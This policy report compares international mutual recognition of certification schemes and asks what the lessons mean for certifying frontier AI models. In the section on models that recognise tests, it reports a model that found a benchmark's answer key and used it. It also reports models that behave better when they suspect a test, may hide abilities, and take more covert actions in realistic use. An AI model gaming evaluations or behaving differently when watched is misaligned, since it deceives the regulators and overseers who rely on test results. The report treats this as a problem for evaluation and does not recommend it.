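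They also warn that compatibility between two countries' systems explains an outcome only if someone measures it independently of that outcome. The same warning applies when the explanation is that evaluations were not comparable. For the Common Criteria, the evidence is independent, because anyone can see beforehand whether a test prescribes each step or relies on the evaluator's judgement. The evidence is weaker for medical devices, because the main sign that regulators could not judge each other's evaluators is that they never approved enough of them, which is nearly the same as the failure itself.

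In *Standards for global markets*, Büthe and Mattli (2010) studied who gets their way in the private bodies that write most international product standards, chiefly the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. They analysed 1,385 survey responses from standards managers and experts in five industries in the United States and four European countries. Large majorities of both Americans and Europeans expected standards to move to the international level, but 93% of the Europeans thought standards should be written primarily at that level, compared with 52% of the Americans.

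Büthe and Mattli (2011) argue in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* that the fit between domestic and international institutions matters more in these negotiations than raw power. Europe and the United States are evenly matched in power, so power alone should have left them about equally content. A European country usually has one national standards body, organised much like ISO, which hears of proposals early and presents a single position. The United States has hundreds of competing bodies that keep information for their own members. Büthe and Mattli report that the pattern is reversed in finance, where American institutions present a single position and American interests tend to prevail.

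The security cases partly support this. A single American scheme, NIAP, dealt with the other Common Criteria members, and the 2014 text largely followed NIAP's approach. For the 1998 agreement, several American agencies negotiated with one department of the European Commission. The American side still did not get worse terms, but its regulators did not carry out commitments that its trade officials had signed.

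The cloud scheme fits the theory badly. France had a capable national agency, a clear position and early involvement, which should have made it effective, but it ended up in a stalemate. The voting rules may explain why. ISO and the IEC can overrule an objection that has no technical basis, but EU governments may object to a certification scheme for any reason. *'The sovereign cloud' in Europe* (2024), a study of the cloud scheme, argues that the objections to ownership rules came from conflicts between member states over who would gain and lose. That fits the French companies' investment in SecNumCloud and the Dutch and Polish deals with American providers, but explains less about the Baltic states, which were also worried about Russian hackers.

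### Five ways out and what each cost

The Common Criteria members settled their dispute by narrowing mutual recognition. Nicolaidis and Shaffer recommend something like this as a first step, with the scope widening as confidence grows. The 2014 text allows wider recognition for products with a collaborative profile, but a profile can take about four years to write. Twelve years later, vendors who need a high assurance level abroad still pay for repeated evaluations, so in practice the narrow scope has lasted.

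SOG-IS kept high-level recognition by limiting it to fewer countries, which made it easier for them to check one another. Four issuing authorities need six working relationships to know each other's work first-hand, while the 18 in the worldwide arrangement need 153. The limit disadvantaged countries outside the group, whose laboratories could not issue certificates that the group would accept at those levels. Because the group's own laboratories worked from one shared list of attacks, they could also all miss the same flaw, as with ROCA.

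In 2026 the European Commission moved the dispute over ownership rules into a separate law. In *EUCS and the Future of Cloud Certification* (2025), Eurosmart had instead proposed amending the Cybersecurity Act so that certificates could include non-technical requirements, with a "High+" level for the strictest services. It then welcomed the separate law in *Making CADA Deliver* (2026), so at least one supporter of ownership rules was prepared to accept that approach. The Commission's choice should give buyers a clearer certificate, but it also means a second contested law and national assessments that may still divide the market.

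FedRAMP 20x shifted the evidence toward automated checks, which take less work to review and stay up to date. These checks confirm that known safeguards are in place but don't test for unknown weaknesses, and FedRAMP's own staff still have to review the submissions.

For drug inspections, regulators spent years observing each other's work. Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised* reports that the FDA needed five years to assess 28 member states, and that Congress first had to change the law on trade secrets. The early gains were modest. According to ECA Academy's *MRA*, the FDA cut its routine inspections in the EU by 25% in 2019, although recognition was complete only from July of that year. The FDA has since assessed 18 EU authorities for veterinary medicines and has agreements in force with Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

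Observing each other's work is the most convincing remedy when regulators can't compare their evaluations, because it gives them the knowledge they lacked. It would not have resolved the dispute over the cloud scheme, because France objected to American ownership, which observing Irish auditors would not have changed. Moving a dispute to another law would not have helped the FDA, which had no political quarrel with Europe and wanted to know whether European inspectors were competent.

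### How much a few cases can show

Six obstacles that can each be present or absent give 64 possible combinations. The table's eight rows cover only five of them, if a decisive obstacle simply counts as present. The worldwide Common Criteria and FedRAMP share one combination. The electrical safety annex, the medical device and drug annexes, and aircraft certification share another, yet aircraft certification worked and the three annexes failed. Something outside the list must explain the difference, and the most likely candidate is that each aviation regulator's own airlines needed the other side's aircraft. But a motive to cooperate was not enough for drug inspections, since the FDA already wanted to save on European inspections in 2001.

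The rows are not independent either, because three come from one treaty and many of the same governments belong to both Common Criteria arrangements. Anyone filling in the table also knows how each case ended, so they may be tempted to call an obstacle decisive in hindsight.

Comparisons between cases that differ in little besides the obstacle to agreement deserve more weight than the table as a whole. The EUCC and the cloud scheme went through the same procedure, network devices and other products fall under the same Common Criteria text, and the drug annex involved the same regulators before and after they began observing each other. In each comparison, the outcome changed along with a particular obstacle, but other things differed too. For example, the cloud scheme had a much larger market at stake than the EUCC.

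These cases don't show how often shared certificates stall. Correia de Brito and colleagues counted more than 130 mutual recognition agreements and found that governments rarely report how the agreements work in practice. Expectations should probably be low even where conditions are good. Pelkmans, in *Mutual Recognition in Goods and Services*, concludes that mutual recognition on its own contributed only modestly to free movement inside the EU, which has a common court and common laws.

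FedRAMP shows that a scheme can stall without any rivalry between states, and the electrical safety annex shows that the six obstacles are not a complete list. Only the EU cloud scheme supports the claim that ownership criteria can block a scheme whose technical work is finished. The Cloud and AI Development Act will test that claim. If the member states pass levels 3 and 4 with the ownership rules intact and without a long dispute, ownership is a weaker obstacle than the cloud scheme suggested, and France's wish to keep SecNumCloud explains more of the delay.

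## How governments assess frontier AI models today

No government certifies frontier AI models in a form that other governments have agreed to accept. Several governments test models or make developers report on their own tests, but each works under its own rules and keeps most results confidential. OpenAI's FedRAMP certificate for ChatGPT covers how the company protects the service and its customers' data, but not what the model could help an attacker do.

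| Arrangement | Who tests | Compulsory? | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | The National Security Agency and other federal agencies | No | Neither the thresholds nor the results |
| US agreements with developers | CAISI, a federal testing centre | No | Some evaluations |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | The developer, plus an outside auditor in Illinois from 2028 | Yes, for large developers | Developers' safety frameworks |
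| EU AI Act | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses | Yes | Mostly summaries |
| International network of institutes | Government institutes, on sample models | No | Methods and findings of joint tests |
| China's registration | The provider, then the regulator | Yes, for services open to the public | A list of registered services |

### The American order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gives the government 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in an earlier version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

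The order gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for developers. The process includes a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models cross it. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

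The government gets access for up to 30 days before the model goes to partners such as banks and power companies, so the public may wait longer than a month. A developer could, for example, give a model to the government on 1 September, to banks and power companies on 1 October, and to everyone in November.

The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court if, for example, officials leaked their secrets or took too long.

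A model is designated "covered" for being good at hacking, so the designation is almost the reverse of a security certificate. A buyer would learn from it that the model was powerful, but not whether its safeguards worked. The process also leaves out other dangers that governments worry about, such as help with biological weapons.

### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department took much blunter action against two Anthropic models, the publicly sold Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Officials cited a way to bypass the models' cyber safeguards. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, says the immediate cause is disputed, and that some people blame Anthropic for sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission.

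The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department used an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports and takes effect without a public rule or consultation. This letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

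American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A German engineer in Texas on a temporary visa would need a licence, while an American on holiday in Paris would not. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore have shut out some permitted users and let through some who needed a licence. Anthropic would have had to check the citizenship of every user, including people who reached the models through other companies' software. It said it could not do this at short notice, and it switched the models off for everyone.

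On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, after government testing. By then, Fable 5 had been unavailable for 18 days.

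The department relied on two legal grounds, both open to challenge. The first lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second concerns the risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for seeing that risk, but finds no precedent for using it to justify a rule covering all foreigners worldwide.

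The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export bureau had said that remote access to software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that legislators think it lacks that power now, although Congress also passes laws to settle doubts. A company with staff in Canada that used Fable 5 sued to overturn the order, but the withdrawal came before any ruling.

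Foreign customers learned from this that a certificate from their own government would have done little to protect their access. A hospital in Lyon could have bought Fable 5 with every French approval and still lost access overnight, because the developer is subject to American law.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that American allies were among those waiting to see the rules. On 4 August the White House went through the framework with several large technology companies. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, and Fortune (2026) reported that most of the industry did not know which models it covered, what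 its thresholds were or who the trusted partners were.

On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House's framework for testing AI models was secret (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), and it was still secret a month later. One unknown listed in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) is whether the framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a British or European institute could test an American model only after its release.

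The NSA has taken a leading role. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

A second federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, already tested models by agreement. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Developers may give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers can then measure capabilities that the public version's safeguards may hide. NIST says it renegotiated earlier agreements at the same time to match the administration's priorities. Some of CAISI's work is public, unlike the NSA's benchmark, which is classified.

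The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is an example of what "voluntary" meant in the first weeks. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report cited in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

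Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article for the think tank Center for American Progress, that these events amount to a licence in all but name. OpenAI had good reason to agree to a request because it had just seen the government take a competitor's products off the market. Conner also suspects that the administration acted partly out of hostility to Anthropic, because the Defense Department had been trying since February to label the company a "supply chain risk". The Center opposes the administration on most things but accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same.

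However, OpenAI called the limited launch a short-term step while it helped design a repeatable process, and the delay lasted 12 days. The label will be easier to judge once a developer has refused such a request and released its model anyway, and the consequences are known. Outsiders cannot currently tell whether the government applies the same threshold to every company, because the threshold is secret.

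The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, objects to the structure of the assessments rather than the politics, because the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides who meets it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that existing government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models and that federal agencies keep the final decision, as in FedRAMP. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

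These centres may do little work for outside clients, so they would not depend on the developers' money and would lack the incentive that Anderson blamed for leniency in Common Criteria laboratories. Their independence from developers would do less to reassure a foreign government, because the centres Liu names work under contract to the American defence department.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it calls for four levels of checks, including evaluators from outside the companies and independent oversight by their boards. Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The promise to use outside evaluators means little until somebody decides who qualifies and what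 they must test, and the accord is too short to do that.

### State laws

Three states have gone further than the federal government by passing laws that bind AI companies. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's law also starts in 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But developers largely write their own frameworks, and *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), notes that none of these laws guarantees that a framework is good enough. A developer whose framework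 promises only one weak test a year can comply with it by running that test. ARI also sees no healthy market of independent verifiers yet, and Illinois has about a year to find competent auditors.

### The European Union's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based and whoever owns it. In that respect it is more open than the EU's plans for cloud services. Since August 2025, developers have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of freely available open models are exempt from some of these duties.

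EU law places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. California's law on frontier models sets a threshold ten times higher, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU's strictest duties but outside California's law.

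The code of practice, written by independent experts for the Commission and published in July 2025, sets out practical steps for meeting these duties. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply, while others must find their own way to convince the Commission. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

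Under that chapter, a company writes a framework setting out which risks it will test for and what level of risk it will accept. Before it releases a model, it sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. It must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless it can show that the model is as safe as another that has already been through the process, or it looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none.

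The second exception reflects a shortage of evaluators, but it also gives a company that wants to avoid scrutiny a reason to put little effort into advertising for them. The Cybersecurity Act requires evaluators to be accredited, but nobody accredits evaluators of AI models. The company judges whether they are qualified, and the AI Office can disagree afterwards.

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

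One authority does all this for the whole EU, so the 27 governments don't need to judge one another's evaluators, which the cloud scheme would have required, and a developer cannot look for the most lenient country. But the Commission issues no certificate. A company that hears nothing after submitting its report can keep selling the model, and neither a buyer in Europe nor a regulator in Japan receives a statement that the model passed.

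Technical standards might eventually provide something closer to a pass mark. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. The European standards bodies have so far focused on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications, and missed their original 2025 deadline for that work. No official European standard exists for general-purpose models, so the code serves in its place for now. The Act provides for certificates in some high-risk cases, but they apply to a finished product, and the model inside it is not certified separately.

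### The institutes' network and its joint tests

Government institutes that test AI models are the most likely place for states to learn whether they can rely on one another's work. Britain and the United States created the first ones in 2023. In November 2024, ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name as the British and American institutes had already done.

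The members have run three joint exercises, each of which tested the testing as much as the models.

In the first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They examined its general academic knowledge, whether it made things up when asked about a text it had been given, and how well it worked in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results. One laboratory might give the model a few worked examples before each question, or run a compressed copy to save computing power. Both choices are reasonable, but a pass would mean little if it depended on them.

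The second exercise, which members completed in February 2025, tested safeguards in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on topics such as privacy, crime and attempts to talk a model out of its rules, and gave them to two openly available models. The models' safeguards held up better in some languages than in others. Each institute had an AI system grade the answers and people check the grades, and their level of agreement also varied. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may partly answer it in Telugu, and an automated grader may then record that answer as a refusal.

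The third, in July 2025, moved on to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. Singapore's institute led the tests for fraud and for leaking sensitive information, and Britain's led the cybersecurity tests. The participants said they were studying how to run such tests, not comparing models. That was sensible, because an agent can take a different route each time it tries a task. If it succeeds in three attempts out of ten in one laboratory and five out of ten in another, the difference may be due to chance or to how each laboratory set up the tools.

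The exercises resemble the trial attacks that SOG-IS members set for applicants, but the network's members do not use them to decide whose results to trust. Members have not agreed to accept one another's findings, set a pass mark or declare any model safe. The network cannot make a developer hand over a model. Proposals for an international body to certify models come from outside the network.

Pairs of institutes have worked together more closely than the whole group has. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, sharing findings and methods. NIST lists another joint exercise by the two among CAISI's recent work. Each institute still reports to its own government, which decides what to do with the results.

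### China's registration and testing

China's system is the closest to certification, because it has a written test, pass marks and an official list. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Systems used only internally or for research are exempt.

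A national standard describes the assessment. It took effect in November 2025 and closely follows an earlier official document. The company, or an assessor it hires, draws up at least 2,000 test questions on 31 kinds of risk, including content that undermines the state, discrimination and copyright infringement. It then tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses almost everything.

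The company sends its results to the regulator's provincial office, which can run its own tests before the national office decides. The regulator had registered more than 300 services by spring 2025. Registration gives the Chinese public some assurance about content and the government a good deal of control over it, but it reveals little about the dangers that the American order addresses. A model could score 99% on the registration tests and still be excellent at hacking. The NSA's benchmark would not measure political content, such as criticism of the Communist Party.

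The US government's CAISI has evaluated two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June. Both are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download and run them, so CAISI needed no agreement with the developers or with Beijing. The closed models that American companies sell are much harder for a foreign government to examine, because it can query the public version but cannot remove the safeguards without the developer's help.

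## Which obstacles would recur in certifying frontier AI models

A forecast for frontier AI models has to rely on the earlier cases and on what testers have learned about models since 2024. It also depends on what states would certify, because the obstacles to certifying a regulator differ from the obstacles to certifying a model.

### The proposals

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states, modelled partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that audits how well each country oversees its airlines. Governments would agree on minimum standards for civilian AI, and each government's regulator would apply them to developers on its territory. The new organisation would audit the regulators, and would monitor companies itself only where a state wanted that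 help. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states advanced chips. Similarly, the FAA can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards.

Auditing regulators rather than models would avoid some of the earlier obstacles. Auditors would not have to keep up with every new model or see developers' secrets. Secrecy matters because, as Trager and colleagues note, some states probably used the international nuclear agency to learn about other countries' technology. But a good regulator can still miss something. EASA had good reason to rely on the FAA in 2017, and both approved the 737 MAX.

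The import ban is the weak point. Trager and colleagues argue that it reverses the usual problem of enforcing a treaty, because once the bans are in national law, states would have to act together to avoid enforcing them. That would work well against a state whose products others can do without, but most of the leading models come from the United States, whose June 2026 order rules out mandatory licensing. The United States would probably fail an honest audit, and the other members would then have to ban the AI products they rely on most. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that in December the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a much milder measure, a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, because Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone.

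Other proposals would certify the model or share parts of the work. Under *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), national regulators could eventually use independent tests to decide whether to allow a high-risk model's release, and could order more tests or stronger safeguards first. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, wants the government institutes to help write international standards. She describes three possible groups: the countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI safety, the United States and other signatories together with China, or every country. All three could work in parallel. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) argues that the institutes' expertise would make standards better and quicker to write.

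The closest thing to mutual recognition is a proposal in *Looking ahead* (2025) for the EU's AI Office and Britain's institute to align how they set and measure risk thresholds. The goal is "mutual risk measurement recognition", in which each would accept the other's measurements but could decide for itself what to do about the risk. This is close to the weak form of recognition usually found in trade agreements.

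Governments have not gone even that far. In September 2026 the leaders of about 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked for mandatory testing before release and for UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and "enable verification". The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when the text came out (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). In November Britain, France, Japan and six other governments signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), along with companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. They committed to a common evaluation framework and to publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format so that others can compare them. They did not promise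 to accept one another's results, and the American government did not sign.

### Ownership criteria

Ownership rules had strong backers in the cloud dispute partly because European cloud companies would have gained from them. Far fewer companies outside the United States and China build frontier models, and a government that shut out foreign-owned models would leave its own ministries and businesses with weaker ones. The EU's AI Act already applies regardless of ownership. Ownership should therefore be a weaker obstacle for a certificate that describes what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold.

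The underlying worry is no weaker. Buyers lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days in June 2026 because its developer is subject to American law, and testing the model could not have revealed that risk. Governments will probably handle it through rules for procurement or for the cloud services that run the models. The dispute could return if a European developer caught up with the American ones and lobbied for protection. It could also return if Chinese models became the cheapest good option for public bodies, though the EUCC has accommodated Huawei without such a dispute.

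### Why two laboratories would disagree about the same model

Doubts about foreign evaluators arose in almost every earlier case, and they would be stronger for AI models because how a laboratory questions a model can change the result, as the institutes found in their first joint exercise.

The international network of government institutes finished its first guidance on testing, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), in July 2026. It lists the settings that evaluators should record because they affect scores, including the wording of the prompts, the "reasoning effort" (how much work the model does before it answers) and whether the developer's safeguards were on. The choice of hosting company also matters. Answers can vary even when the tester sets the model's randomness to zero.

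The number of attempts a laboratory allows can greatly change the success rate it reports. Suppose a model succeeds at a type of hacking task in 30% of its attempts. One laboratory allows a single attempt and reports 30%. Another allows ten and counts a success if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the second laboratory reports 97%. Both figures are correct, but the second is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the first to one who would be caught after a single failure.

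Evaluators also differ in how well they draw out a model's abilities (elicitation). The guidance warns that poor elicitation can make a model look much less capable than it is, and cites British work in which larger budgets led to higher success rates on hacking tasks. A low score, like a penetration test that finds nothing, may therefore only mean that the evaluator missed something.

Chance can also make laboratories' results differ. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the Canadian industry ministry's site, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. If the evaluator repeated the test with similar questions, the score could plausibly fall between 74% and 89%. With a pass mark of 80%, one honest laboratory could pass the model and another could fail it. This problem, at least, is easy to reduce by asking more questions. With 2,500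 questions, the margin shrinks to about 1.5 points either way.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a smart card, an AI model can behave differently because it is taking a test, and adding more questions does not solve this. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence that developers and a government institute have published. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it. Anthropic also looked inside its models for signs that they recognised a test, and found them in about 26% of problems from a well-known programming benchmark and 16% of a test for destructive behaviour, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

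The best evidence that recognising a test causes a model to behave better comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation group. A model took more covert actions when they suppressed its reasoning about whether it was in a test, and fewer when they introduced such reasoning.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in ordinary use:

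*ED* = *P*(test) − *P*(use)

In the paper's worked example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the standard allows at most 10% in use. If the differential (the rate in tests minus the rate in use) is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 5 − (−20) = 25%, so a model that passed the test exceeds the limit. The 20 points are invented, but the paper also proves that an average score cannot rule out such a gap. For example, a test might mix obvious test questions with realistic ones in equal numbers. One model behaves well on every obvious question and badly on every realistic one, while another behaves well half the time on both. Both average 50%, so their scores would not distinguish them however many times the test was run.

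States could rely on some of each other's test results more than others. If an American laboratory gets a model to break into a server, the model has that ability, whether or not it recognized the test. A finding that the model could not do something is less secure, because a model may hide an ability. A finding that it misbehaves in fewer than 10% of cases is weaker still, since a Japanese laboratory with a more realistic test might find 25%. Outside evaluators can look for such differences by comparing the model's answers in obvious tests and realistic ones. Examining the model's internals requires deeper access, which the developer controls.

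### No agreed pass mark

Even if two governments measured the same thing, they would have to agree on which results are too dangerous. The network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results. By early 2026, members and companies had not settled whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", an account of how the measured ability would lead to harm, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute. Without such an account, nobody can say whether succeeding at 40% of a set of hacking tasks is dangerous. The EU's code of practice lets each developer decide what level of risk to accept. China's registration test has pass marks, but mainly for content.

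The guidance also leaves out tests of AI agents, attempts to break safeguards, and tests of how a model is inclined to behave. Governments most want assurance on these subjects. The guidance covers automated tests, mostly of what models can do. A group of experts could specify these as precisely as the Common Criteria members specified tests for network devices, though NIST still calls its own practices for such tests "preliminary". The network plans to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

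European smart-card authorities learned to trust one another's judgement-based tests by watching each other work. Ten network members would need 45 such pairwise relationships. The United States, Britain, the EU and Japan would need only six among themselves, the same number the four original smart-card authorities needed.

### Accepting a result one may not see

Secrecy was a smaller problem in the earlier cases. Under the Common Criteria, the evaluator's full report is confidential, but the standard and the claims made about the product are public. With AI models, the test itself may have to stay secret. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains detailed questions and answers about making one. A full account of how testers got past the safeguards would help criminals do the same. Developers may also train later models on published questions, intentionally or not,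 in which case a high score shows little except that the model has seen the test. For these reasons, ISED recommends that evaluators withhold such material from the public and share it only with vetted parties such as other government institutes.

A government that runs a secret test on a model hosted by its developer may reveal the questions to the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly. Britain might therefore hesitate to share its best questions with another country's institute, which would send them to a company that Britain does not regulate.

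*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes that the two institutes share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. This seems workable for CAISI, which ranked the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro using nine public benchmarks and one internal test, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. A foreign institute could therefore repeat nine of the ten tests. The approach is much less workable for the NSA's classified benchmark. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an opinion piece from the think tank CEPA, says governments do not want to depend on classified American assessments.

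Two governments could partly check each other's secret tests without exchanging questions. Each would run its own test on the same ten open-weight models, and they would compare rankings. If the rankings matched, each would have some reason to believe the other's result for an eleventh model that only one of them could test. The comparison would not catch a danger that both had overlooked, and the agreement might not hold for a model far more capable than the ten.

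Secret tests will probably keep states from recognizing each other's certificates for biological and hacking risks unless the states do something of this kind. Secrecy matters much less in testing reliability or performance in different languages, because evaluators can publish most of their material.

### Governments that control access to the model

In the earlier cases, a national security reservation was mostly a condition of agreement. With frontier models, a government can go further and stop foreign evaluators from testing. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An official said that the government wanted to secure American systems first and that this had been its policy for every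 new frontier model. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, the second time in a month that it had not submitted a model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

The administration dropped the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal is a good reason not to treat the block as permanent. But the British institute can test models only if developers let it, and a request from Washington was apparently enough to interrupt the testing. The official's reason would apply again to any model with new hacking skills.

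This obstacle is therefore stronger for models, and it could be decisive for the first time. If only American agencies can test a model before release, other governments can either accept the American result or wait to test the model until it is public, and neither option is mutual recognition.

### Few national schemes to protect

France held up the cloud certificate to save SecNumCloud. Few governments have a comparable scheme for models, so this obstacle is weaker for now. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the most important gap in testing outside the EU is a lack of authority, not capability. Several governments know how to test a model but have no power to require testing.

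Governments are building their own schemes for checking AI. Canada is developing a Trusted AI Certification, according to ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*. Japan's 2026 procurement guideline already requires tests of the generative AI that government bodies buy. Illinois will require audits from 2028. Each scheme will acquire staff, approved assessors and companies that have paid to comply, all with a reason to keep it, so states would find it easier to agree on a common scheme in 2027 than in 2032.

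### Time and people

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, then released Mythos 5 by June and Mythos 5.1 by September. An EAL4 evaluation takes one to two years. If a developer releases a version every three months, about four newer versions would be out by the end of a one-year evaluation. Short reviews also add up if governments run them one after another. The American order allows 30 days, and if the EU, Britain and Japan each took another 30, the last of them would get the model after four months. Governments could test at the same time, but each would still repeat the others' work.

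Models also change after release. A developer may adjust the safeguards, or a host may run a compressed copy, so the version in use is no longer the one that was certified. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* recommends testing throughout a system's life. Japan's guideline requires new checks after a "major" update, which leaves room to argue about what counts as major. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so a certificate for those safeguards would apply only to the original file.

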